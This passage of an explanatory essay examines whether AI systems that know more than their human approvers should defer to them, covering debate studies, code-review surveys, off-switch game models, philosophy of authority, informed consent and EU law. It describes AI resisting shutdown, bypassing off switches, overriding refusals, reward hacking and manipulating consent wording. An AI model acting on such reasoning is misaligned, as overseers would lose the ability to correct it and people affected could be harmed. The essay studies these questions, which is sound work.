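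In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a more favourable result for debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each of 507 people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, then chose again after seeing AI systems argue about the statements.

| What people saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
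|---|---|---|
| Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, assigned to argue for a right or a wrong answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AI debaters, with several people's votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with debate are statistically significant, but they are easier to achieve than they look, because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. A single judge scored less than eight points above the 50% expected by chance. The single adviser was also at a disadvantage, because it sometimes had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. A diagnostic system that argues only for what it considers the right diagnosis would probably do better.

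AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about replacing human judges with weaker AI models. Debate may still be useful in training, where a judge's errors can average out over many cases. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted) compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. In other work they cite, debaters trained this way also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

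### What reviewers want before they approve

Programmers already approve a great deal of work done by AI. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries in October 2026 about what they require before accepting a change to a program. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Written by a person | Written by AI |
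|---|---|---|
| Working through the critical cases themselves is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if some uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They pause the review if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. They also relied less on how much of the code the tests covered. This is sensible if the AI also wrote the tests, because an AI that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

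These reports describe what people say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Working through critical cases is also hard for a reviewer who knows less about the program than the AI does, since she may not know which cases are critical. She could ask another AI to suggest some, then run the program on them to check whether the results are right.

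The concern about ownership resembles STOC's demand for an explanation. Code that passes every test today may need fixing in a year, so a reviewer can reasonably want to know who will be able to fix it.

### Claims that resist checking

Checking helps a weaker party most when the specification is right and the claim breaks into parts she can check. The histoplasmosis diagnosis partly fits this description. The physician can confirm the facts behind it and order a test for the fungus, even though she cannot weigh the findings as well as the system does.

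The recommendation to give him the drug is harder to check, because "best for him" is not a precise claim. Two treatments may offer different mixtures of risk and benefit, and no test result can show which mixture is better. Matters of taste are hard to check for the same reason. A company can check that a proposed advertisement is the right length and contains no false statements, but if two sides debate whether it is any good, the judge may simply choose the side whose style they prefer.

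Long-run effects are also difficult because nobody can check them before the decision is made. A city council that has to approve an AI's plan for a new district can check the cost of the pipes and whether the roads are wide enough for fire engines, but it can't look up whether people will still want to live there in 40 years. Debaters can divide that question into smaller and smaller forecasts, but the judge still can't find out which are right before the council votes.

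Checking every claim in a proposal can miss what the proposal leaves out. Suppose the system correctly compares three drugs and recommends the best of them, but never mentions a fourth that is gentler on the kidneys. Debate has an advantage over checking claims one by one, because a critic might point out the missing drug. But the critic has to know about the drug and have a reason to mention it. It also has to know that the man cares more about his kidneys than most patients do. If neither he nor the physician has told either system this, both systems may treat the omission as unimportant.

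## Whether a better-informed AI has reason to accept a human no

A human's refusal is effective only if the AI accepts it or something else enforces it. In the emergency department, the pharmacy enforces the physician's decision by keeping the drug locked up until she signs. Software agents often face no such control. If a manager refuses a change, an agent with broad permissions may be able to make it by another route, or word its next request so that she says yes. So it matters whether the agent has a reason of its own to respect her answer.

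Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal can give an AI a reason to resist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose building an AI that pursues whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. A refusal then gives it information about its own goal. In their game, the AI has an action in mind that is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action would harm her. The AI has three options:

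- **Act** without asking, which is worth U.
- **Stop**, which is worth 0.
- **Ask** and wait, which is worth U if she approves and 0 if she refuses.

Suppose the human knows U and refuses exactly when it is negative. Asking is then at least as good as either alternative:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value the AI expects from asking, and the right side is the value of acting or stopping, whichever looks better given what the AI knows now. The left side can't be smaller, because the human picks the better of U and 0 in every possible case, while the AI has to make one choice for all cases. It is strictly larger whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, even if the AI is 99% confident that the action is good.

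The result holds only if the human's answer reflects what the action is worth to her. If she refused at random, asking her would amount to choosing randomly between acting and stopping, and the AI would do at least as well by choosing the better option itself.

### What human mistakes do to the result

Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth −2 on average and stopping is worth 0. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, asking is worth

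$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

This is positive as long as e is below about 43%, so the AI should ask even someone who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. But if it gathers more evidence and becomes 95% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so asking is best only if e is below about 9.5%.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is best if the error rate is below |
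|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

An approver who is right 70% of the time is worth asking when the AI is 80% sure, but not when it is 95% sure. Once the AI is certain, asking does more harm than good if there is any chance the human will be wrong. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

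The same condition can be written in terms of the approver's catch rate c and false alarm rate f. An AI that would otherwise act gains from accepting her refusals only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{P(\text{good}) \times \text{gain}}{P(\text{bad}) \times \text{loss}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a refusal, which was about 4.5 on the rough estimate for Claude Code's users. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, an agent that reasoned this way would accept their refusals only if running a dangerous command did more than 220 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Some commands probably meet that condition, such as one that deletes a company's only copy of its records. An AI can therefore have reason to defer to people who are much less reliable than it is when the possible losses are large.

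This reverses the argument from superior context. The AI in the game favours whoever is more likely to choose well, and as the knowledge gap grows, that is more often the AI.

A better-informed AI still has reason to ask about anything the human knows better. A diagnostic system might be 99% sure that a patient has histoplasmosis but only 60% sure that he would accept the treatment's risk to his kidneys. It should ask him about the risk, even if it has no reason to ask the physician about the diagnosis.

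### Listening without obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how a small error rate can remove an AI's reason to defer to a human. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. Rob does better to book without asking if her answer misleads it more than about 1.2% of the time, whether because she misspeaks or deceives herself about what she wants.

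Alice's answer would still be useful to Rob, as long as Rob didn't have to obey it. If her answers mislead 2% of the time and she says no, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, so booking against her stated wishes is worth about 2.8. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring, because an AI that defers gives up the option of hearing a no and going ahead anyway.

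Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a slip, if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without having to specify their preferences correctly in advance. If Rob's deference depends on its initial beliefs, someone has to get those right instead, which may be just as hard. The stakes can also be much higher than a hotel booking. Neth borrows Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

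Neth also questions whether an AI would always value information. The proof assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, but a real system may not meet either assumption. Current language models have no obvious design feature that would make them do so. The game is therefore better evidence of an ideal AI's reasons to defer than of how today's systems behave.

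### Fully updated deference

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that if an AI defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned all it can.

Suppose the AI has three theories of what people want. It starts acting on one of them, and people reach for the off switch. It drops that theory and gives each of the other two a probability of 50%. In invented numbers, pursuing the right theory would score 100, pursuing the wrong one 0, and a compromise 50. Without the AI, people would pursue their goals less efficiently but still score 60. The AI should let them switch it off, because its expected score is only 50 whether it picks one of the two theories or compromises.

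But the AI can also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then score nearly 100. An AI that expects to learn the answer later has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, they wrote, it might disable the off switch, learn from them and then decide.

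Designers can't preserve the AI's reason to defer by making it believe that it will never learn what people want. The AI has that reason only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects their goals, and if behaviour does reflect goals, the AI can learn them by watching people. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could remove, the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and act as though it had a fixed goal.

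A milder version could arise with an ordinary AI office assistant. At first it asks a manager to approve every booking. After several thousand bookings, it predicts her answers so well that when she unexpectedly refuses one, she has usually made a mistake. If it deferred to her only to find out what she wanted, it now has little reason to ask.

### Right models and wrong ones

Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He replied in part that staying switched on to gather information is an action, so the AI should propose it like any other. People have nothing to fear from this action if it is certain to be harmless, but otherwise they may object, which gives the AI a reason to ask.

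Russell also argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the right one from the start. If they had treated the right goal as possible, the AI would gradually learn what people want, and by the time it stopped deferring to them, it would be doing what they wanted. Even if its final goal were slightly wrong and people got only 99.9% of what a perfect AI could give them, they would probably still be much better off than without it.

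Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before its model is right. He thinks every learning rule that anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted but still wouldn't let them shut it down. The exchange ends with the two disagreeing about whether an AI could form a wrong model of human wishes that nobody could correct.

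Russell's reply seems right about an AI whose model is correct, because such an AI would overrule people only when they were mistaken about what they wanted. But an AI with a wrong model would be just as confident, and would also explain each refusal as a human mistake. An approver who knows less than the AI can't easily tell whether its model is correct.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple programming error could make an AI ignore a human no. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The human knows which case applies and tells the AI what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI prefers the risky option in both cases, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. It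 also ignores instructions to shut down, since it values shutdown at 0. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the best outcome is worth.

If designers instead force the AI to obey shutdown instructions, the human can earn 0.9 on average. This advantage disappears if the AI finds a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey therefore recommends giving the AI a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and ensuring that the AI has no incentive to remove it.

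### When obedience costs value

A rule of always obeying has a drawback too, because the AI will follow mistaken orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an AI that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the human values, and may disobey an order that doesn't seem to serve those values. They prove that the best possible AI obeys every order only if the human always gives the best one. If the human doesn't, the AI does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows orders only when they are right. The worse the human's orders are, the more the AI eventually gains by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn from them.

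These results assume that the AI's model includes everything the human cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of those things from the model. The AI then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than an AI that obeyed blindly. For example, a travel assistant with no concept of noise might treat a manager's refusals of cheap hotels beside the motorway as mistakes. Adding irrelevant things to the model did much less harm. The AI became more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

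Milli and colleagues suggest a test for considerations missing from the AI's model. The AI obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each could be the best choice under any preferences its model allows. If too many orders fail this check, it keeps obeying. This improved results in their simulations, but Carey points out that the test can miss other errors. If an AI can't tell a good action from a bad one, it may think it has predicted every order correctly while doing the wrong thing each time.

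Milli and colleagues conclude that AI systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err towards obedience in the meantime. This is sensible while models of human preferences are unreliable. It also means accepting some worse decisions, and the harm from these grows as AI systems get better at spotting human mistakes.

### Private information on both sides

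In the original off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each side knows something the other doesn't. Although both still want the same outcome and the human reasons perfectly, the best joint plan sometimes has the AI bypass the off switch.

In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that is written for either the old version (legacy code) or the new one (modern code), and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

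| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks the human before running the code. If she has version 1.0, running it is worth +3 or −5 with equal probability, or −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5 with equal probability, or +2 on average, so she approves. Refusing is worth 0, so the average over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.

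The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code gains 3 on one version and loses 1 on the other. When the AI asks, the woman can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, where the code gains 5. The average gain is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. This is the best possible plan, although it sometimes runs code she would have refused if she had known it was legacy code.

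If the AI could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make the right choice every time, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. That condition is hard to meet when an agent has spent a day exploring a company's software and its manager has half an hour. They also prove that an AI never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the human knows.

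Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the woman knows only the first digit of her version number, the AI's best plan is to always ask, which yields an average of 1. If she knows the full number, the best plan yields 4/3, but under it the AI runs one kind of code without asking. Her extra knowledge makes her answers about the other kind more useful, but only if the AI asks solely when it has that kind, so that she can infer which kind she is being asked about.

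Limited communication can also make an AI defer less. Garber and colleagues show that adding a single possible message can turn an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. For example, a message with two settings can tell the human which of two problems has come up, but using it for a third would make it ambiguous, so the AI may do better to handle the third without asking. A short summary on an approval screen could in principle reduce deference, even though people might expect it to do the opposite.

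The file example depends on the woman knowing what a question from the AI means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes what can happen when the human doesn't know this. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf and detects that a bracket is failing. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she values the grab at +49 and would approve it. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and in this model the robot can't cancel the grab on its own. It expects her to say yes, so it goes ahead without asking, and the shelf probably collapses.

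If she and the robot both understood a question as a warning, she would stop the robot, and the incident would cost 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that people and machines can reach this understanding over repeated rounds. But an approver who says yes to almost everything gives such a robot little reason to warn her.

In Garber and colleagues' model, the AI bypasses the human only when doing so improves the result by the measure the two share. This is a problem only if that measure leaves out something the human cares about, which the researchers consider likely in practice. The model also assumes that asking the human carries no penalty and that the game lasts a single round. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes to such assumptions can make an AI resist correction even in the original game.

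### Deference on another basis

An AI that defers because the human knows more loses that reason once it knows more than she does. It may still have reason to ask what she wants, or to check with her when a mistake would be disastrous, but these reasons also weaken as it learns to predict her answers. Deference that lasts beyond this point needs another basis. Developers who want to keep AI under human correction usually argue that nobody can yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust.

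Several proposals try to build in deference that doesn't depend on what the human knows. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an AI separate values for deference, for keeping the off switch usable and for doing its task. He ranks them so that no gain on the task can outweigh the safety values. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts updates to it, even if the original goal had nothing to do with human wishes. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns when to ask from the rewards its designers set, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences.

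These approaches may matter more in practice than the original game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will usually have settled goals instead of well-founded uncertainty about them, although it acknowledges rival views. But lasting deference is hard to design. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

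Deference of this kind can also lead to worse results. In the file example, an AI that always asked and couldn't say which code it had would earn 1 instead of 1.75. People might reasonably accept that loss if they couldn't tell whether the AI's model of their wishes was right, but the AI would have to accept some refusals despite good evidence that they were mistaken.

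## Grounds for human decision rights other than knowledge

Many ordinary arrangements let people make decisions that others know more about. An adult may refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends, and voters may reject a policy that nearly all economists support. These arrangements conflict with the premise of the argument from superior context, which is that whoever has the better relevant knowledge should decide. If that premise is true, an AI that accepts a refusal from someone who knows less than it does is leaving the decision to the wrong person.

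### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has the right to decide. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he puts the challenge as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund considered the proposal that economists should get more votes because they know best. He argued that even if they do, the proposal needs a further principle tying expertise to authority.

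Estlund argues against epistocracy, which Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, defines as rule by those who know best. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the usual case for it is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims, but Estlund denies the third, that those who know should rule. His objection would therefore still stand if AI systems knew the right answer to every political question.

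He does not think all authority is illegitimate. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he says his question is a real one that sometimes has a good answer. But he thinks a claim to expertise can justify power only if reasonable people could generally accept it, and reasonable citizens can doubt that economists or college graduates make better political decisions. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us". That may be a fair complaint about majority rule, but it doesn't give experts a claim to power.

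Estlund's point about reasonable doubt is weaker for a diagnosis than for politics, because a laboratory test can show who was right about a fungus. But his question still applies. A heart surgeon knows more about hearts than her patients do, but that doesn't entitle her to operate on them without their consent.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a reply by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who accepts that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule but argues that incompetence can be a reason to deny someone power over others. For example, a defendant can object to jurors who ignored the evidence without claiming that an expert should have tried the case. Brennan's reply hardly affects the man in the emergency department, who is deciding about himself. It is a much bigger problem for the physician, because he can question her authority if she can't tell a right diagnosis from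 a wrong one.

### Raz's test and its exception

Joseph Raz answered Estlund's question with a condition that an AI might meet. Under what he called the normal justification thesis, one person has legitimate authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the first's directives than by using his own judgement. The authority's power comes from the service it provides, not from its rank or its own interests.

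Such authority varies from person to person. Raz gives the example of a government that has authority over most people about the safety of drugs but perhaps not over an expert pharmacologist. An AI system could be an authority on lung infections for most physicians but not for a specialist in fungal disease. Raz also thought that people must be able to find out who has authority over them, because otherwise they can't benefit from that authority. A hospital that keeps no record of how often its AI system is right therefore couldn't treat the system as an authority, even if it were excellent.

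The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a person can have every reason to follow an expert's instructions without owing the expert obedience. An investor who ignores good advice about his pension is being foolish, but his adviser has no right to demand that he follow it. This seems right about the adviser, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should let the system's recommendation take effect without a physician's signature, because the hospital can do that without anyone owing the system obedience.

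Raz held that following an authority is justified only on matters where getting the decision right counts for more than making it oneself. Converting a drug dose from milligrams per kilogram is such a matter, since nobody loses much by leaving it to software. Choosing whom to marry is the standard example of a decision that matters more to make oneself. A matchmaking system might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people think she would lose something important by having to accept its choice.

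The exception covers decisions that mostly concern a person's own life and are valuable partly because that person made them. Most approvals of AI proposals don't fit this description.

| Decision | Usual decider | Does deciding for oneself count for more than deciding well? |
|---|---|---|
| Which infection a patient has | Physician | No |
| Whether to risk his kidneys for a better chance of a cure | Patient | Usually |
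| Whether a code change does what the company wants | Manager | No |
| What kind of district a town wants to build | Residents, through their council | Often, as a group |
| Whether the new district's pipes are wide enough | Council engineer | No |

The table separates questions that a single signature usually covers. When the physician signs for the drug, she accepts a diagnosis, a forecast of the drug's side effects and a judgement that the man should take the risk. Only that judgement falls under Raz's exception, and it is the man's to make.

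The exception also depends on how much worse the person's own choice would be. Deciding for oneself may be worth a somewhat worse holiday, but not a house that collapses. As AI advice improves, people lose more by ignoring it, so the exception may no longer cover some decisions it covers now. But someone who keeps the right to decide can still follow the AI's advice or tell it to choose for them.

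### What a patient's yes does

Medicine has long experience with approval by someone who knows less. The man in the emergency department knows less about his illness than his physician, who knows less than the system, yet the hospital may not treat him without his consent while he can decide. His consent is valid only if he can understand and weigh the choice, receives adequate information, and is not forced or deceived.

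In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill explain what a patient's consent does. People normally have a duty not to cut, drug or inject one another. A patient who consents waives that duty for a particular person, action and purpose, so an injection that would have been an assault becomes permissible.

A patient's consent doesn't show that a treatment is right, because the conditions for valid consent concern how he came to say yes. A man can validly agree to a drug for an infection he doesn't have, and a physician who made the diagnosis carelessly is still at fault after he signs. His consent doesn't oblige anyone to treat him either, since the right to refuse a useful treatment doesn't include a right to demand a useless one. Hospitals therefore rely on other checks, such as drug trials, licensing and the physician's judgement. If her judgement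 no longer adds anything, the patient's consent can't replace it as a check.

Consent also requires much less knowledge than judging a diagnosis. Manson and O'Neill reject the idea that patients need complete information, and ask for honest communication that the patient can follow and use. The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a risk of about 9–10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born severely disabled. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would find significant. By this standard, the man needs to be told about his kidneys but doesn't need to follow the system's reasoning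 about fungi.

Manson and O'Neill also point out that people consent to an action under a particular description. Someone who agrees to take "an antifungal" hasn't thereby agreed to take "a drug that may destroy your kidneys", even if they are the same drug. Likewise, a software user who approves a setup script without being told that it will delete his photographs has not agreed to the deletion.

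Whoever writes the description therefore has a lot of power. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they saw the results as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they saw the same results as chances of death. An AI trained on approvals could learn which wording gets a yes from which patient. Every sentence it showed the man might be true, and his consent could still be invalid because the system had manipulated him into it.

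### Deciding about someone else

The right to refuse treatment is much weaker when someone else's body is at stake. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but courts regularly order transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on the same religious grounds. Parents decide on the child's behalf, and a court can overrule them if their decision is bad enough, even though their beliefs are as sincere as the adult patient's.

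The physician is in a similar position. She may refuse to sign because she believes the drug will harm the man, and many people would say she should never have to give a treatment she thinks is wrong. That is a good reason to let her step aside, but it doesn't justify letting her keep him from getting the drug at all, since another physician could sign instead. To justify giving her a veto, the hospital has to show that the veto serves him, usually by showing that she catches mistakes.

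A manager who approves an AI agent's code also lacks the patient's ground for deciding. The company owns the software and has the right to run it badly, but the manager has only the part of that right that the company has delegated to her. If the company lets the agent change the software without asking her, it doesn't violate any right of hers. A user who approves changes to his own files is closer to the patient, because he has the right to delete his own novel even if the agent correctly predicts that he will regret it.

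Elected officials have a further ground for holding decision rights because voters can remove them at the next election, unlike an AI system. Estlund's requirement of general acceptability gives voters reason to want decision-makers they can remove. But this argument supports giving officials control over an AI system's goals and limits more than it supports having a clerk approve each of its decisions.

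### Knowing what people want

People seem to know their own wishes best. If so, they would still know more than the AI on that one question. Researchers have tested something close to this in medicine, where hospitals usually ask a relative what a patient who can no longer speak for themselves would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that compared such predictions with patients' own answers about imagined illnesses. The relatives and other chosen representatives were right 68% of the time.

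In a 2007 follow-up, Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule based on what most people say they want predicted patients' treatment choices about as well as surrogates did. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use facts such as a patient's age and sex. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a person's own writings and medical records to predict what that person would choose. They argue that this is feasible, but they don't test such a model on patients.

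These studies challenge relatives and physicians, who also have to guess what a patient wants. But they can't show that a predictor is more accurate about a patient's wishes than the patient is, because a prediction counts as correct only when it matches the patient's own answer.

A system could know better than the man how he would feel later. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to record their moods over a week. The two groups' moods were about the same, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much less happy. The man may therefore overestimate how miserable kidney failure would make him. That is an excellent reason to tell him about the study before he decides, but not to treat him as though he had already changed his mind, because he may care about things other than his mood, such as being able to travel.

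Correctly predicting that someone would say yes is also different from getting their permission. If a hospital stopped asking patients and relied on a system that predicted their choices with 95% accuracy, it would be wrong about 50 of every 1,000 patients. It would also lack permission from the other 950, because it never asked them.

OpenAI's October 2026 update to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, allows a model to point out consequences that a user has overlooked, such as that he may regret an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has made (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the document in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). A user who once asked the model not to let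 him order sweets on impulse now asks for a cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore his earlier request, and flatly refusing would take that request too far. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

When a patient can't decide for himself, a good predictor of his preferences would be a serious alternative to his family, but he may care about more than accuracy. Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported in 2000 on two American studies in which very old or seriously ill patients were asked about resuscitation decisions that might arise after they lost the ability to decide. More than 70% in each study wanted their family and physician to decide, even over their own stated wishes. These patients gave others the right to decide for reasons that had little to do with who could best predict their preferences. A hospital that replaced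 their families with a more accurate predictor would be overriding one of their wishes to satisfy others.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

If a drug destroys a patient's kidneys, he can demand an explanation from a physician and sue her, but he can't do either with a diagnostic system. Many people therefore want a human signature on every important decision, even if the human adds no knowledge.

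Accountability can mean compensation, explanation or blame, and a signature helps with some of these more than others. If the man needs compensation, the hospital or its insurer can pay without the physician's signature. If he wants an explanation of the choice, she can tell him only that the system recommended the drug and is usually right. If he wants to blame her, she may not deserve it, since on Sterz and colleagues' account she isn't responsible for a proposal she had no way to judge.

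The person who approves an AI system's decision may get the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, quotes this description and warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

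The first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

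Vasquez had more control than Elish's description suggests, since she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But the company had assigned her to watch a machine that seldom failed, a dull job that people do badly. The physician who can't recognise histoplasmosis has a better excuse, because she could pay perfect attention and still approve the wrong drug.

Threatening to blame approvers can also distort their decisions. Suppose a physician expects 100 units of trouble if she signs for a wrong drug, but only 5 if she delays a right one. To protect herself, she will refuse whenever the chance that the drug is wrong is above about 4.8%. If both mistakes are equally bad for patients, she should refuse only when that chance is above 50%. If the hospital instead punished anyone who wrongly overruled the system, she would sign nearly everything.

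In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein argues that organisations use human overseers partly to distribute liability. He distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator, or an input to a supply chain, and thinks each spreads control and accountability differently. His claim that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight is too strong, since Google's raters improved on an AI fact-checker when they judged only the sentences where it was least confident. But he is right that making a person responsible doesn't give her control.

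Accountability is a good reason to have an identifiable person or organisation behind every AI system, and to choose one that could have done something about a failure, such as whoever bought the system, tested it or decided where to use it. A physician who signs at the end of the process is often the easiest person to identify, but may have had the least influence on whether the system was right.

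### What European law asks of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

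An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

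The guidance is awkward for an approver who knows less than the system. Suppose the physician has good evidence that the system is right far more often than she is, and so accepts its diagnosis almost every time. She may be doing what she should for her patients, but to an outside observer she will look like a rubber stamp. She could show that her involvement is real by overriding the system more often, but that would probably harm some patients. The guidance avoids this conflict only if she can recognise at least some of the system's mistakes.

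The TechDispatch, which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, explicitly connects meaningful oversight with knowledge. It defines oversight as meaningful if the human's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By this definition, an approver who overrides a good system on hunches isn't providing meaningful oversight, however hard she thinks about each case. It also lists several common assumptions as flawed, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that they know what to do.

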